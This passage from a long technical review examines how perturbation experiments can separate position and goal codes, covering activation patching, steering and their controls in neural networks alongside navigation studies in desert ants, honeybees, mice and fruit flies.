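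Davies replies that a double dissociation is evidence rather than logical proof, and that its weight depends on how much more probable it is under one theory than under another. In Plunkett and Bandelow's network, the chance that two damaged copies picked at random form a double dissociation is about 1.3 in a million. If a network with two separate routes produced such pairs more often, finding one would favour the two-route theory, although other evidence could still outweigh it. Neuropsychologists seldom know how many ordinary patients there were for each striking pair, but researchers who perturb a trained agent can count every case. Reporting the result for every network and every run therefore gives far stronger evidence than showing the best example of each kind.

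### Dunn and Kirsner's objection

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic a double dissociation. For example, a robot might have one dial that sets how much it trusts landmarks over its count of wheel turns. With the dial high, it scores 90 in an ordinary room and 30 in a room where someone has moved the landmarks. With the dial low, it scores 30 in the ordinary room and 90 in the altered one. The two settings pass Shallice's test because each is better at a different task, even though they differ only in the position of one dial. Shallice's test relies on the assumption that more of a resource never hurts performance, but turning this dial up lowers the score in the altered room.

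Their alternative is the reversed association, in which scores on two tasks move in opposite directions across some conditions and in the same direction across others. Suppose a third robot, with a worn motor, scores 20 in both rooms. Turning the dial down from high lowers one score and raises the other, so no setting could lower both scores from 90 and 30 to 20 and 20. A second process must therefore be involved.

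Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, explain that this inference requires each task score to only rise, or only fall, as a single process gets stronger. One score must then also only rise, or only fall, as the other rises, so a single process cannot produce a reversed association. If the scores can rise and then fall, for example because performance is best when the process is at an intermediate strength, one process can produce any pattern. Kadlec and van Rooij also show that the two processes need not be independent of each other.

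Even when its assumptions hold, a reversed association shows only that at least two processes exist. In the robot, these are a dial and a motor, neither of which is a position code or a goal code. To claim that one set of activations encodes position and another encodes the goal, researchers need evidence about what each set represents.

### Why a shift is better evidence than silencing

Silencing either the position code or the goal code makes a navigator miss its goal, so the two interventions look alike on a navigation task. To dissociate the codes, an experimenter would need other tasks that each depend on only one of them, such as indicating which corner the animal is in and indicating which corner holds food. These tasks may differ in difficulty, which would reintroduce the resource artefact.

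Shifting the position code moves a comparator's endpoint in the opposite direction from the same shift to the goal code, so a single task can separate the two codes. Difficulty can make an agent miss, but it can't explain a miss of three metres to the south after the position code has been shifted three metres north. If a damaged agent stopped at a random place on a 20 by 20 metre floor, it would land within a metre of the predicted spot less than one time in a hundred. The experimenter can also vary the size of the shift and check that the endpoint moves in proportion.

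Suddenly silencing a brain region can also disturb the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The paper recommends stating in advance what operation a component performs, and deriving from it what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same.

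Shifting a code is harder, because the experimenter has to know the code well enough to write a new value into it. An imprecise edit may produce a pattern that represents no place, which amounts to a lesion.

### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces a network's activations with ones the same network produced in another run. To shift an agent's position code three metres north, for example, a researcher would copy in the position code from a run in which the agent was three metres further north.

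1. Run the network with the agent at its real place and record the movement it chooses. This is the target run.
2. Run it again on a counterfactual input that differs only in placing the agent three metres further north, and save the activations. This is the source run.
3. Repeat the target run, but at one layer and one moment overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
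4. Compare the new movement with the one that the shifted position predicts.

When the overwritten part is meant to hold one variable of a hypothesised algorithm, the method is called an interchange intervention. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it in work from 2021 onwards. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write it as

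*ĥ* = *A*⁻¹((*I* − *D*) *A*(*h*_target) + *D* *A*(*h*_source))

Here *A* converts the activations to coordinates where each variable has its own slots, *D* selects the slots of the variable to be replaced, and *I* − *D* selects the rest. *A*⁻¹ converts the mixture back into activations.

The conversion matters because two codes can share units. For example, an agent in a corridor might have two units, one encoding position plus goal and the other position minus goal. When the agent is at 2 metres and its goal is at 10, the units' activations are 12 and −8. In the source run, the agent is at 5 metres with the same goal, and the activations are 15 and −5.

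Copying only the first unit gives 15 and −8, which represents a position of 3.5 and a goal of 11.5. The distance between them is still 8, so the steering does not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the unit is unrelated to position. Copying only the second unit gives 12 and −5, or a position of 3.5 and a goal of 8.5. The distance is now 5, the same as if only the position had moved to 5 metres. The behaviour therefore fits the prediction, but the explanation that only the position changed is wrong, because the edit moved both codes by 1.5 metres in opposite directions. Adding and subtracting the two units recovers the separate variables, which the researcher can replace one at a time.

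*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same idea to lesions. In recurrent networks of 256 units that judge either motion or colour, it zeroes a combination of units (a subspace) for each kind of judgement in turn and scores how far the resulting loss in performance is confined to that task.

Researchers usually have to train *A* until the edited network behaves as the hypothesis predicts, so they risk finding whatever they set out to find. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear *A* can match a network to any algorithm. A linear *A* is safer, and the result should hold on starts and goals not used to train it.

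A patch can also be too wide. If it overwrites a whole layer, and everything later depends only on that layer, the network must behave as it did in the source run, whether or not it has a position code. A researcher can detect a wide patch by choosing two runs that differ in both position and goal. Say the target agent is at (0,0) with its goal at (10,0), and the source agent is at (0,3) with its goal at (0,13). Transferring only the position should produce an arrow from agent to goal of (10,−3), which occurs in neither run. A patch that also transfers the goal will produce the source run's arrow, (0,10).

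The opposite problem is that later parts of the network may undo a narrow patch. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers disable some attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A navigating agent may also re-localise after the patch, because its camera image or input text still shows its true position. A language model that keeps working out its goal from its prompt, as Sen Sharma and colleagues propose, could restore the goal in the same way. Researchers can detect this by reading the code again some layers or steps after the patch. If the old value has returned, unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the network ignores the code, and the patch must cover the later layers or every time step.

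### Adding, erasing and swapping

Steering needs no source run. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations, often in the direction that a probe has picked out. If a linear probe reads the agent's north coordinate as *w*·*h* + *b*, adding

*e* *w*/|*w*|²

to *h* raises the reading by exactly *e*. With *w* = (3,4) and a shift of 5 metres, the vector to add is (0.6, 0.8), since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

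The edit is calculated to move the probe's reading by the right amount, so the change in the reading cannot confirm that the edit worked. Adding (1.67, 0) to the same activations would also raise the reading by 5 metres, but the network may respond quite differently. A probe picks a direction that predicts position well, but the network may use a different direction that usually varies with it.

Erasing a direction removes the part of the activations that lies along it, by replacing *h* with

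*h* − (*w*·*h*/|*w*|²) *w*

The probe then reads the constant *b* wherever the agent is. For a comparator, this may amount to freezing the position code at one value, though it is usually described as removing the information. If that value is the origin and the goal is at (10,0), the arrow from position to goal stays at (10,0) during the erasure, and the agent should walk east through its goal and keep going. A researcher who recorded only the success rate would see a failure and miss that the agent's path fits the comparator rather well. If erasure changes nothing, the network may be reading position from a copy in some other direction.

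Some agents receive their goal as a separate input vector, which a researcher can replace with the vector for another place. This is the least disruptive of the four edits because the network normally receives vectors of this kind. It also reveals the least about the inside of the network, because it is equivalent to giving the agent a different instruction, which an agent with memorised routes could also follow. In a recurrent network, memory of the old goal may persist after the swap and blend with the new one. If the designers made the vector by recording activity at the goal, it may encode the heading or the view from that spot as well as its location.

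### Activations outside the normal range

Copying, adding and erasing can all put a network into states that it never reaches by itself, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how much this matters. Grant and colleagues prove that copying individual units does this for nearly any arrangement of natural states, given enough copies. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius *r*, combining the first coordinate of the state at the far right with the second coordinate of the state at the top gives a point *r*√2 from the centre. This point is outside the disc, so the combination never occurs naturally, even though each coordinate is normal. They also tested three popular methods on real networks, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ from each other.

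*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a precaution of this kind by replacing the activity of a selected 0.1 per cent of neurons with the values they would have had on an alternative input. The paper describes this as keeping activations within the model's natural distribution. This is better than setting them to zero, but as the disc shows, values that are each ordinary can still form an unusual combination.

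An edit that produces an unnatural state is harmless to claims about the network's overall behaviour if the next layers ignore the unusual part. Grant and colleagues build a tiny network whose next layer does not ignore it. Inputs of class A give a positive score through one of two hidden units, and inputs of class B give zero. Adding the average difference between the two classes' hidden states to the hidden state of a B input makes the score positive. In one of two cases, however, the whole score comes from a third hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input, so the positive score does not prove that the researcher has found the direction for "A". Moving the edited state back among the natural A states makes that unit inactive again, and the score is no longer high enough to count as A. In an extended version, the same edit gives the expected answer in some contexts and a third,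 unrelated answer in others, so a test in only one context could miss the fault.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered language model almost surely enters states that no prompt produces. Because there are only countably many prompts, adding a vector to one natural state has no chance of landing exactly on another. Even a vector built to hit a natural state at one word misses at the next. The theorem matters to anyone who uses steering to infer what a user could cause by typing a prompt. Exact reachability is too strict a test for a perturbation experiment, since a state a billionth away from a natural one also counts as unreachable. How far the edit moves the model from its natural states, and in which direction, matters instead.

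Codes for angles make the distance problem easy to see. If a network represents headings as points on a circle, the straight line between two opposite headings passes through the centre, which represents no heading, so steering halfway along it removes the heading signal. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the natural activations, on tasks such as working out which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve changed the answers smoothly and in order, while steering in a straight line led to outputs far from any the model normally gives. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reported a similar result for steering the average of a language model's predicted numbers.

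Strong steering makes activations less natural. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself to have the desired effect. The paper trains a second model on normal activations and uses it to move steered states back towards them while keeping their meaning. Grant and colleagues instead penalise unnatural states when searching for *A*. In a synthetic test, this cut the measured departure from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They caution that a smaller departure lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but does not remove it.

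An easier step is to measure and report how far patched activations depart from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score the outputs of other models, records each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation that lies more than 2 standard deviations from their average. If a flagged patch also has a large effect, the library labels the effect as probably spurious. In a component with hundreds of dimensions, even undisturbed activations can lie well beyond 2 standard deviations by this measure, so the threshold should come from normal runs.

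Shifting a navigator's position code unavoidably creates some departure from normal conditions, because the code normally agrees with the view and the shift is meant to break that agreement. The experimenter can at least keep the shifted positions and goals inside the room where the agent trained.

### The controls

A full test of the two codes needs at least four controls, run on the same agents and trips as the shifts.

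The researcher should also add vectors of the same length in many random directions and compare where the agent ends up. If these move the agent as far as the position shift does, the effect comes from disturbing the network in general. This control is easy to pass because, in a layer of 1,000 units, a random direction typically overlaps with any given direction by about three per cent. A random vector as long as one that shifts position by three metres would therefore shift it by roughly ten centimetres. A tougher control is to add a vector along a direction that the network uses for something else, such as wall colour, or along the difference between two natural activations chosen at random.

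A positive control shows that the method can change behaviour when it should. Without one, a null result might mean that the agent ignores its position code, that the researcher edited the wrong layer, or that the software has a bug. Overwriting a whole layer is a useful control because it has to reproduce the source run, but it does not show that a narrow edit can work. A better control applies the same kind of edit to a quantity the agent certainly uses. The most demanding control is to train or build a small agent with a known comparator, then check that the whole procedure finds both codes and moves the endpoint by the right amounts.

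The third control is a patch that should change nothing. Copying a run's activations back into the same run must leave every output identical, and any difference is a bug. The researcher should then copy the supposed position code from a run with the same position and goal but a different irrelevant detail, such as the agent's earlier route. If the agent behaves differently, either the patch has carried over something besides position or patching itself does damage.

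Finally, shifting one code must not change the readout of the other. To check this, the researcher shifts the position code and reads the goal with a separate probe, then shifts the goal code and reads the position. If the probe directions for position and goal are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.3, steering the position three metres north also moves the goal reading 0.9 metres north. An agent that compares the two codes perfectly would then stop 2.1 metres south of its goal instead of three, and would seem to use its position code only partly. To avoid this, the researcher can steer along the part of the position direction that is at right angles to the goal direction, scaled up until the position reading moves by the full three metres. Both readings should come from probes that the researcher did not use to design the edit, and from a later layer as well as the edited one.

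## Animals that are moved or given a false sense of distance

The simplest outside disturbance is to carry an animal to a new place. Researchers have done this most often with desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis*, which forage alone on North African salt pans with almost no landmarks. An ant may wander more than a hundred metres from its nest before it finds a dead insect and then runs straight home. It judges direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance mainly from its own steps.

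### Ants carried to a new site

Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999), in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, trained ants to fetch food from the end of a 15-metre channel, then carried 21 of them from the feeder to a bare test ground. The ants ran parallel to the channel, with a spread of about six degrees, and then began to search for the nest, although it was not nearby. A comparator would produce this response if an animal were moved without detecting it.

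The ants ran in the right direction but stopped too early, after 11.1 metres on average, about a quarter less than the channel's length. Ants that had walked a 10-metre channel also stopped early, after 6.9 metres. Channel-trained ants seem to stop early on open ground even without any manipulation of their sense of distance, so manipulated ants are best compared with unmanipulated ants in the same conditions.

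In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) caught ants at a feeder 12 metres from the nest, let each run the first two metres of its way home on a remote field, and then released it half a metre downwind of the nest entrance. Ants normally find the entrance by following the plume of carbon dioxide that drifts from it. More than 90 per cent of these ants ignored the plume and ran away from the nest, following the ten metres left on their home vector. Of the ants that had run their whole home vector before release, 97 per cent followed the plume. Heat and delay don't explain the difference, because ants that waited up to two hours in the sun with ten metres left ignored the plume about as often, although some died during the wait.

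An experimenter can also correct an ant's position code by putting the ant inside its nest. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, the path integrator resets to zero only there. An ant carried from the feeder to the nest entrance runs off in the old homeward direction. If the experimenter instead puts it through the entrance, a few centimetres further in, its current vector resets but its memory of the food survives, and on its next trip it runs the opposite way, towards the feeder.

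Landmarks can guide an ant home without resetting its path integrator. In *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, Andel and Wehner (2004) made homebound ants repeat a familiar landmark route from feeder to nest after they had already arrived. The integrator kept adding up these extra runs until it registered a position on the far side of the nest, and the ants ran away from home.

A displaced animal soon corrects its course if its surroundings help it locate its goal. In *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, ants foraged only 125 centimetres from their nest. When researchers moved them 50 centimetres sideways, they first ran towards where the nest would have been if they hadn't been moved. They curved towards the real nest after about 48 centimetres if moved left, or 65 if moved right.

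### Stilts and stumps

In 2006, a team of German and Swiss biologists tested an idea from 1904 that ants measure distance by their steps. They left the ants' route unchanged but gave the ants a false measure of how far they had walked.

They trained ants to walk ten metres along a plain grey channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they glued pig bristles to the legs of some ants, as stilts, and cut the legs of others at mid-shin. Each ant then took a piece of food and went into a parallel test channel, where it ran homeward until it began pacing back and forth. The biologists took the median of its first six turning points as the place where it expected the nest. Later they put the ants back in the nest, let them walk to the feeder on their altered legs, and tested them again. The table gives the median for each group of 25 ants.

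| Legs | Run home straight after the operation | Run home after walking out on the same altered legs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10.20 m | not applicable |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

An ant walking on stumps takes more steps per metre, so its step count reaches the distance to the nest when it is little more than halfway there. A robot makes the same kind of error when its wheels spin on a rug. An ant on stilts takes fewer steps per metre and runs past the nest. Both errors are in the direction expected of a comparator whose position code runs ahead of the animal's true position or lags behind it.

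Changing the ants' leg length clearly moved the endpoint in the right direction, but stride length alone doesn't account for how far it moved. In high-speed video of other ants, strides averaged 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. Ten metres on normal legs therefore takes about 770 strides, and the same number would carry an ant 11.4 metres on stilts and 6.6 on stumps. The ants on stilts went nearly four metres farther than that. Faster ants take longer strides, but the team could close most of the gap only by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 metres per second, and the ants it timed averaged 0.29. A follow-up by the same group, which adjusted stride length for body size and stepping rate, predicted a 32 per cent overshoot on stilts and a 28 per cent undershoot on stumps. The observed values were 50 and 44 per cent.

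The results from the ants on stilts also rule out the rival explanation that ants measure the time they spend walking. These ants were slightly slower than normal ants, so if they had relied on timing, they would have stopped a little short of ten metres. The results from the ants on stumps could not have settled this, because those ants walked at less than half the normal speed. Timing would have stopped them at about 4.6 metres, and the 5.75 metres they actually walked is about midway between the two predictions.

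The second test checks whether equal errors in two distance measurements cancel. An ant walking home compares the distance it walked out, which sets how far it has to go, with the distance it has walked since. In the first test, the operation came between the two measurements and changed only the second. In the second test, it changed both by the same factor. An ant on stilts takes about 676 strides to reach the feeder, about 90 fewer than normal, and the same number to get home. Both measurements are wrong, but they match at the true nest, and the ants searched there. This result also answers the objection that surgery and glue simply damage the ants.

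Unlike in an ideal cancellation test, the two readings need not come from two separate codes, so neither test rules out the rival account that the animal stores a single vector.

The experimenters also can't be sure that they changed only one input to the ant's sense of distance. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, *Cataglyphis* has two odometers with separate memories, one that adds up strides and another that adds up optic flow, the streaming of the ground across the eye. Stilts raise the eyes and slow the flow, while stumps lower them and speed it up, which would push both groups in the observed directions. This effect is probably small, because the 2006 team covered the channel floor with sand too fine for the ants to resolve, and earlier work put the contribution of optic flow below eight per cent even on a strongly patterned floor.

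A false sense of distance works only if it changes the signal the animal uses to measure distance. In *Stellate Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Are Required for Spatial Learning*, mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor and stopped where they expected a reward. When researchers halved or doubled the speed at which the picture moved, the mice still stopped after the same distance on the treadmill, so the change hadn't altered their estimate of position. Without the treadmill measurements, an experimenter could have mistaken this for evidence that the mice navigate without a position code.

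### A remembered vector and a current one

Homing alone cannot reveal a separate goal code, so trips to food are more informative. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, an ant setting out for a familiar feeder loads a stored food vector, *R*, from long-term into working memory. As it walks, it compares *R* with its current path-integration vector, *C*, and keeps going until the two match. In this report's terms, *R* is the goal code and *C* is the position code.

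Collett and colleagues tested this by sending ants out on the wrong bearing. After several days of training in the 15-metre channel, some ants were let out of a shortened channel that pointed the usual way and others out of a shortened channel rotated by 38 degrees. Ants leaving the unrotated channel ran on an average bearing of 84 degrees, while those leaving the rotated one ran at 58 degrees, turning back towards the food with only a small error. Ants that had only memorised a compass direction would have run at about 84 degrees from both. The outward runs don't give an endpoint because the ants kept a steady direction and never began to search.

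The shortcut experiment in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* used two feeders, A and B, 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest in channels 45 degrees apart. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and two more to A. On the test run, the experimenters removed the food and opened a new channel that led both ways from A, with B's position 4.1 metres away in one direction. When the ants found no food at A, they entered the new channel and searched back and forth.

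Of the 60 two-feeder ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. If the ants had turned at random, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about one time in 70. Of the 17 ants trained only to A, eight turned to one side and nine to the other. Over their first ten turns, the two-feeder ants widened their search towards B, while those trained only to A searched symmetrically around A. The effect is real but modest, since a third of the two-feeder ants turned the other way first.

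The channels also distorted the ants' compass, because an ant in a channel sees only a strip of sky. The size of this error depends on the channel's direction and the time of day. From earlier measurements of the error, the researchers estimated that the distance from A to B would seem to the ants as short as 2.3 metres at some hours and as long as 5.7 metres at others. Ants predicted to overestimate the distance searched further from A than ants predicted to underestimate it. This is much harder to explain as a vague tendency to wander towards B, because the search location shifted with the ants' predicted error.

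The researchers propose that an ant at A goes to B because fruitless searching lowers the weight of *R* for A until the vector for B takes over. As in Cruse and Wehner's simulation, only the goal has to change. Under a rival proposal, the ant subtracts one stored vector from the other without using its current vector. The researchers reject this because the subtraction would work only if the ant set its integrator to zero at A, and the integrator resets only in the nest.

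The test described earlier, in which an animal carried from the nest to A has to head straight for B, would distinguish between the proposals. In preliminary, unpublished trials, desert ants failed to do this. That favours the current vector, but ants may fail to find a shortcut for many reasons, including reluctance to forage after being handled.

### Honeybees after a forced detour

In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues repeated the detour test with flying bees. They trained bees to fly to a feeder at the end of a 12.4-metre tunnel whose patterned walls made the flight seem much longer. They then caught bees leaving the hive and released them into a two-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees off course. A camera below the exit recorded each bee's bearing, usually for less than a second.

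The bees turned back at once. Their bearings centred on the feeder's expected location but varied widely between individuals. Bees released from a tunnel that pointed the right way also centred on the feeder, so the turns weren't just a habit of circling after leaving a tunnel. The results fit a comparator fed by a working path integrator, which should correct for the detour because the bees had flown it themselves.

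The bees' turns fit a simpler rule almost as well, in which a bee resumes its original compass bearing after a detour. After a 45-degree detour, a bee following this rule turns 45 degrees, while a bee taking the true shortcut turns 52. The seven-degree difference is small compared with the scatter, and the researchers say they cannot tell the two apart from the averages. Their evidence for a shortcut is that some bees, tested after several different detours, seemed to converge on one spot. A six-metre detour would separate the two predictions by about 27 degrees, but bees may refuse it, because they already refused many detours of 60 degrees or more and flew back and forth near the release point.

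The same experiment included recruits, bees that had never visited the feeder but had followed a waggle dance, in which a returning forager signals the direction and distance of food. Their bearings also centred on the feeder and were not significantly more scattered than those of experienced foragers, although some pointed more than 90 degrees away. A dance can therefore give a bee a goal location that it has never visited.

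Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, consider the evidence for genuine path integration in flying insects weak. They accept that bees use direction and distance, and describe a radar study in which recruits released up to more than 300 metres from the hive flew roughly the course that would have led from the hive to the food. But they doubt whether bees combine the legs of a winding flight into one vector. Optic flow is an unreliable odometer because it depends on how close the surroundings are as well as on how far the bee flies. In several experiments, bees that had flown a bent route danced the direction of the straight line to the food but the full distance flown. After flying three metres east and four north, such a bee would signal seven metres, whereas a path integrator would give five. The dance may not reflect everything that a bee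 uses in flight, but until experiments with longer detours succeed, the honeybee result supports a comparator less strongly than the ant results do.

### Mice that start from another door

Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, hid food in one of 100 holes in a round arena 120 centimetres across. Each mouse always entered from its home cage through the same door. By the fourteenth trial, the time the mice took to find the food had fallen from more than four minutes to about seven seconds, and their paths had shrunk from 18 times the direct distance to 1.4 times.

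The researchers then moved the cage, with the mouse inside, to a different door. The mice searched where the food would have been if the whole arena had turned with them, an error like that of displaced ants. They did this after rotations of 90 degrees to either side and of 180 degrees, and pictures on the walls made no difference. Other mice learned the task in complete darkness. Mice that entered through a different door on every trial never learned it, even though the food was always nearest the same picture.

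For the shortcut test, eight mice learned one food site, A, over 18 trials and then a second site, B, over nine. On the next trial both were empty. Five mice went to B and then to A, a trip they had never made for food. Two checked A before B, and one returned from B to the start before going to A. During the training at B, however, three of the five had sometimes checked A and then walked directly to B, so they had already taken the route in the opposite direction. The route was probably new to the other two.

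A stronger control used eight more mice, which learned both sites and then entered through the opposite door. They went to the rotated position of B and from there to the rotated position of A. Neither spot had anything to see or smell, and the experimenters had washed and turned the floor between trials, so a cue at the food site could not have drawn them.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the mice have a cognitive map. The ant researchers saw the same kind of shortcut and concluded that stored vectors and a running path integrator were enough to explain it. The mouse data do not distinguish between these explanations, because a comparator would produce the same shortcut.

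### What outside manipulation leaves open

All the results so far are also compatible with an animal that never represents position and goal separately. An ant could leave the nest with one vector pointing to A and another pointing to B, and subtract each step from both. At A, the first vector would be zero and the second would point to B, so the ant could take the shortcut without any code for its own position. Carrying the ant, resetting it in the nest or changing its legs would affect both vectors together, just as they would affect a single position code. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* suggests that ants may activate all their food vectors on leaving the nest, although in its account the ant compares its current vector with whichever food vector is in use.

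Telling these accounts apart would require changing the goal code and leaving everything else alone, which has proved difficult to do from outside the animal. Collett and colleagues came close with a one-way circuit. Ants walked to food through one channel, and the experimenters then carried them to the start of a second channel that led home in a different direction. After several days, the ants' free runs home had shifted to a bearing of 267 degrees, between the directions of the two channels. Their outward runs had also shifted, to 93 degrees, nearly the opposite direction. The researchers propose that the ant stores a single reading at the feeder and uses it for both trips, with its compass turned by 180 degrees. Training that alters the route to food therefore also alters the route home, and nobody has found an outside treatment that changes only one of them.

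Handling an animal can change its goal as well as its position. Foraging ants tend to give up and head for the nest when disturbed, so Collett and colleagues tested outward trips with channels instead of carrying the ants. A displaced forager that runs home may have an intact memory of the food that it has stopped using.

An animal's position error does not by itself determine what it does next. Spehr and colleagues let some ants run off their home vector completely and then search until they were ten metres from where the search began. These ants had a ten-metre vector, like those that ran away from their own nest, but 70 per cent of them followed the plume inside. When the researchers released similar ants beside a foreign nest, a third went in, and the residents attacked them at once. Spehr and colleagues leave open whether the ants keep one vector for homing and another for searching,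 or keep a single vector and treat it differently once the search has begun.

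## Shifting the heading and goal signals of the fruit fly

Experimenters can change both the heading and goal codes directly in the fruit fly's brain, whereas outside treatments could not change an ant's goal code alone. They have made the fly's heading signal jump, moved its goal signal, and recorded from the cells that receive both. This is the most complete case so far of both perturbations in one system, but it concerns direction rather than location. Both codes are compass angles, and no fly in these experiments had to stop at a particular place.

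Mussells Pires and colleagues glued each fly to a holder and let it walk on an air-cushioned foam ball eight millimetres across. A curved screen around the fly showed one vertical blue bar. A camera tracked the ball, and the display moved the bar as the fly turned, so the bar behaved like a distant landmark such as the sun. A hungry, warm fly in this set-up often keeps the bar at one angle for hundreds of body lengths, a behaviour called menotaxis. The angle seems arbitrary and differs between flies, but *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports that each fly keeps its own angle even after twelve hours without a visual cue. The experimenters therefore take the average direction of a long straight walk as the fly's goal angle.

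### The cells that carry heading and goal

The circuit lies in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain. EPG neurons represent the heading as a bump of activity that moves around a ring called the ellipsoid body. Landmarks and the fly's own movements both move the bump, and *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* describes a separate pathway for each. PEN neurons carry the self-motion signal, and in darkness the bump depends on that signal alone.

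The bump's position on the ring has no fixed relation to directions in the outside world. When the bar is straight ahead, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. So an experimenter who moves a signal to a chosen spot in the brain can't predict which bearing the fly will take, only how much the bearing should change when the signal moves from one spot to another.

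Flies need the EPG signal to hold a remembered direction. Giraldo, Leitch and colleagues (2018), in *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila*, silenced the EPG neurons and found that flying flies navigated less well by the sun. Mussells Pires and colleagues taught walking flies a direction by blowing air from that direction for 30 seconds, which made the flies turn upwind. When the air stopped, the experimenters abruptly shifted the bar by 180 degrees. Normal flies turned back to the old upwind direction. Flies with silenced EPG neurons walked upwind while the air was on but did not return to that direction afterwards.

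FC2 neurons carry the goal direction. They too have a single bump of activity, located along the left–right axis of another structure, the fan-shaped body. The fly's 24 PFL3 neurons receive both signals. Each has its heading inputs in one place and its goal inputs in another, and sends its output to the left or right side of the brain. There it connects to descending neurons, which run from the brain to the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025) recorded from one left–right pair of these neurons, called DNa02. The fly's turning speed was proportional to the difference in firing rate between the two cells.

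### Rotating the fly's surroundings

In a virtual rotation, the experimenters turn the scene and leave the fly where it is. Every two minutes, Mussells Pires and colleagues jumped the bar 90 degrees, held it there for two seconds, and then gave the fly control of it again. The fly typically slowed down and turned until the bar was back at its old angle.

A heading signal should move by 90 degrees during the two seconds, while a goal signal should stay put. On average, the EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees (14 rotations in five flies), and the FC2 bump did not measurably move (17 rotations in seven flies). The FC2 bump moved quickly at other times, so it was not too slow to follow the bar.

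The experimenters kept only the seven per cent of trials in which the fly had been walking straight for a long way, came back to within 30 degrees of its old heading, and had a clear signal. The first two conditions were meant to ensure that the fly's goal had not changed, and dropping them raised the share to 59 per cent with generally the same result. The experimenters tested statistically whether the FC2 shifts clustered around zero, which they would have done even if the goal signal had moved by about ten degrees.

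The fly's behaviour alone proves little, because a fly that kept the bar at one place in its field of view would also turn back. The virtual rotations separate the heading and goal signals, which normally move together. Testing whether the fly steers by these signals requires changing them directly.

### Making the heading signal jump

Jonathan Green and colleagues, from the same laboratory as the FC2 work, published the first experiment of this kind in 2019. In Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, the laboratory's head, Gaby Maimon, explains that flies walk in one direction for metres at a time, and that the team wanted to show they do this because of an internal goal direction rather than by chance.

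Exciting PEN1 neurons, a type of PEN neuron, on one side moves the EPG bump as if the fly had turned. Green and colleagues found that the fly then typically turned to compensate for the jump. Rayshubskiy and colleagues repeated the experiment while recording from DNa02. They gave the PEN1 neurons a channel that opens in response to ATP, then puffed ATP onto them about 87 times per fly, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

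A comparator should turn the body right when the heading signal is too far left. The flies mostly turned right after jumps that mimicked a left turn (18 trials) and left after jumps that mimicked a right turn (35 trials). These turns moved the bump back the shorter way round the ring. It returned fully, to within 22.5 degrees of its starting position, in 40 per cent of trials.

That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. In control flies whose PEN1 neurons lacked the channel, the bump jumped only occasionally after a puff, and it returned after 35 per cent of those jumps. Rayshubskiy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a fly with a goal should also correct spontaneous jumps. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the controls cannot show how often a bump would return by chance.

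The evidence on the direction of the turn has a similar weakness, because it comes only from trials in which the bump returned. If the bump jumped 60 degrees and the fly then turned at random, with no goal, a bump that returned to its starting point would have gone the shorter way five times out of six. The observed preference for the shorter way is therefore weaker support for a comparator than it seems. The sample was also small, since four of the eight recordings had too few usable trials to include.

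The DNa02 recordings make it less likely that the corrective turns were random. The left DNa02 cell often fired a burst just before the fly turned left to correct a jump, but on average did not do so before corrective right turns. In one fly, its firing rate explained about half of the trial-to-trial variation in turning speed. The DNa02 cells also carried the ATP channel, so the puff might have excited them directly, but their voltage did not change in the first half second after the puff, and the corrective turn usually came 1 to 1.5 seconds after the jump. Rayshubskiy and colleagues also cite a later study in which destroying both DNa02 cells slowed the turns that flies make to correct errors in the heading signal.

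### Moving the goal signal

Mussells Pires and colleagues moved the goal code by giving FC2 neurons a light-sensitive channel and aiming a laser at one of two sites, separated by about half the width of the fan-shaped body. They alternated between the sites, stimulating each for 30 seconds and waiting a minute before switching. The stimulation moved the bump instead of adding a second one, apparently because active FC2 neurons inhibit the others. FC2 activity fell most in the columns farthest from the laser.

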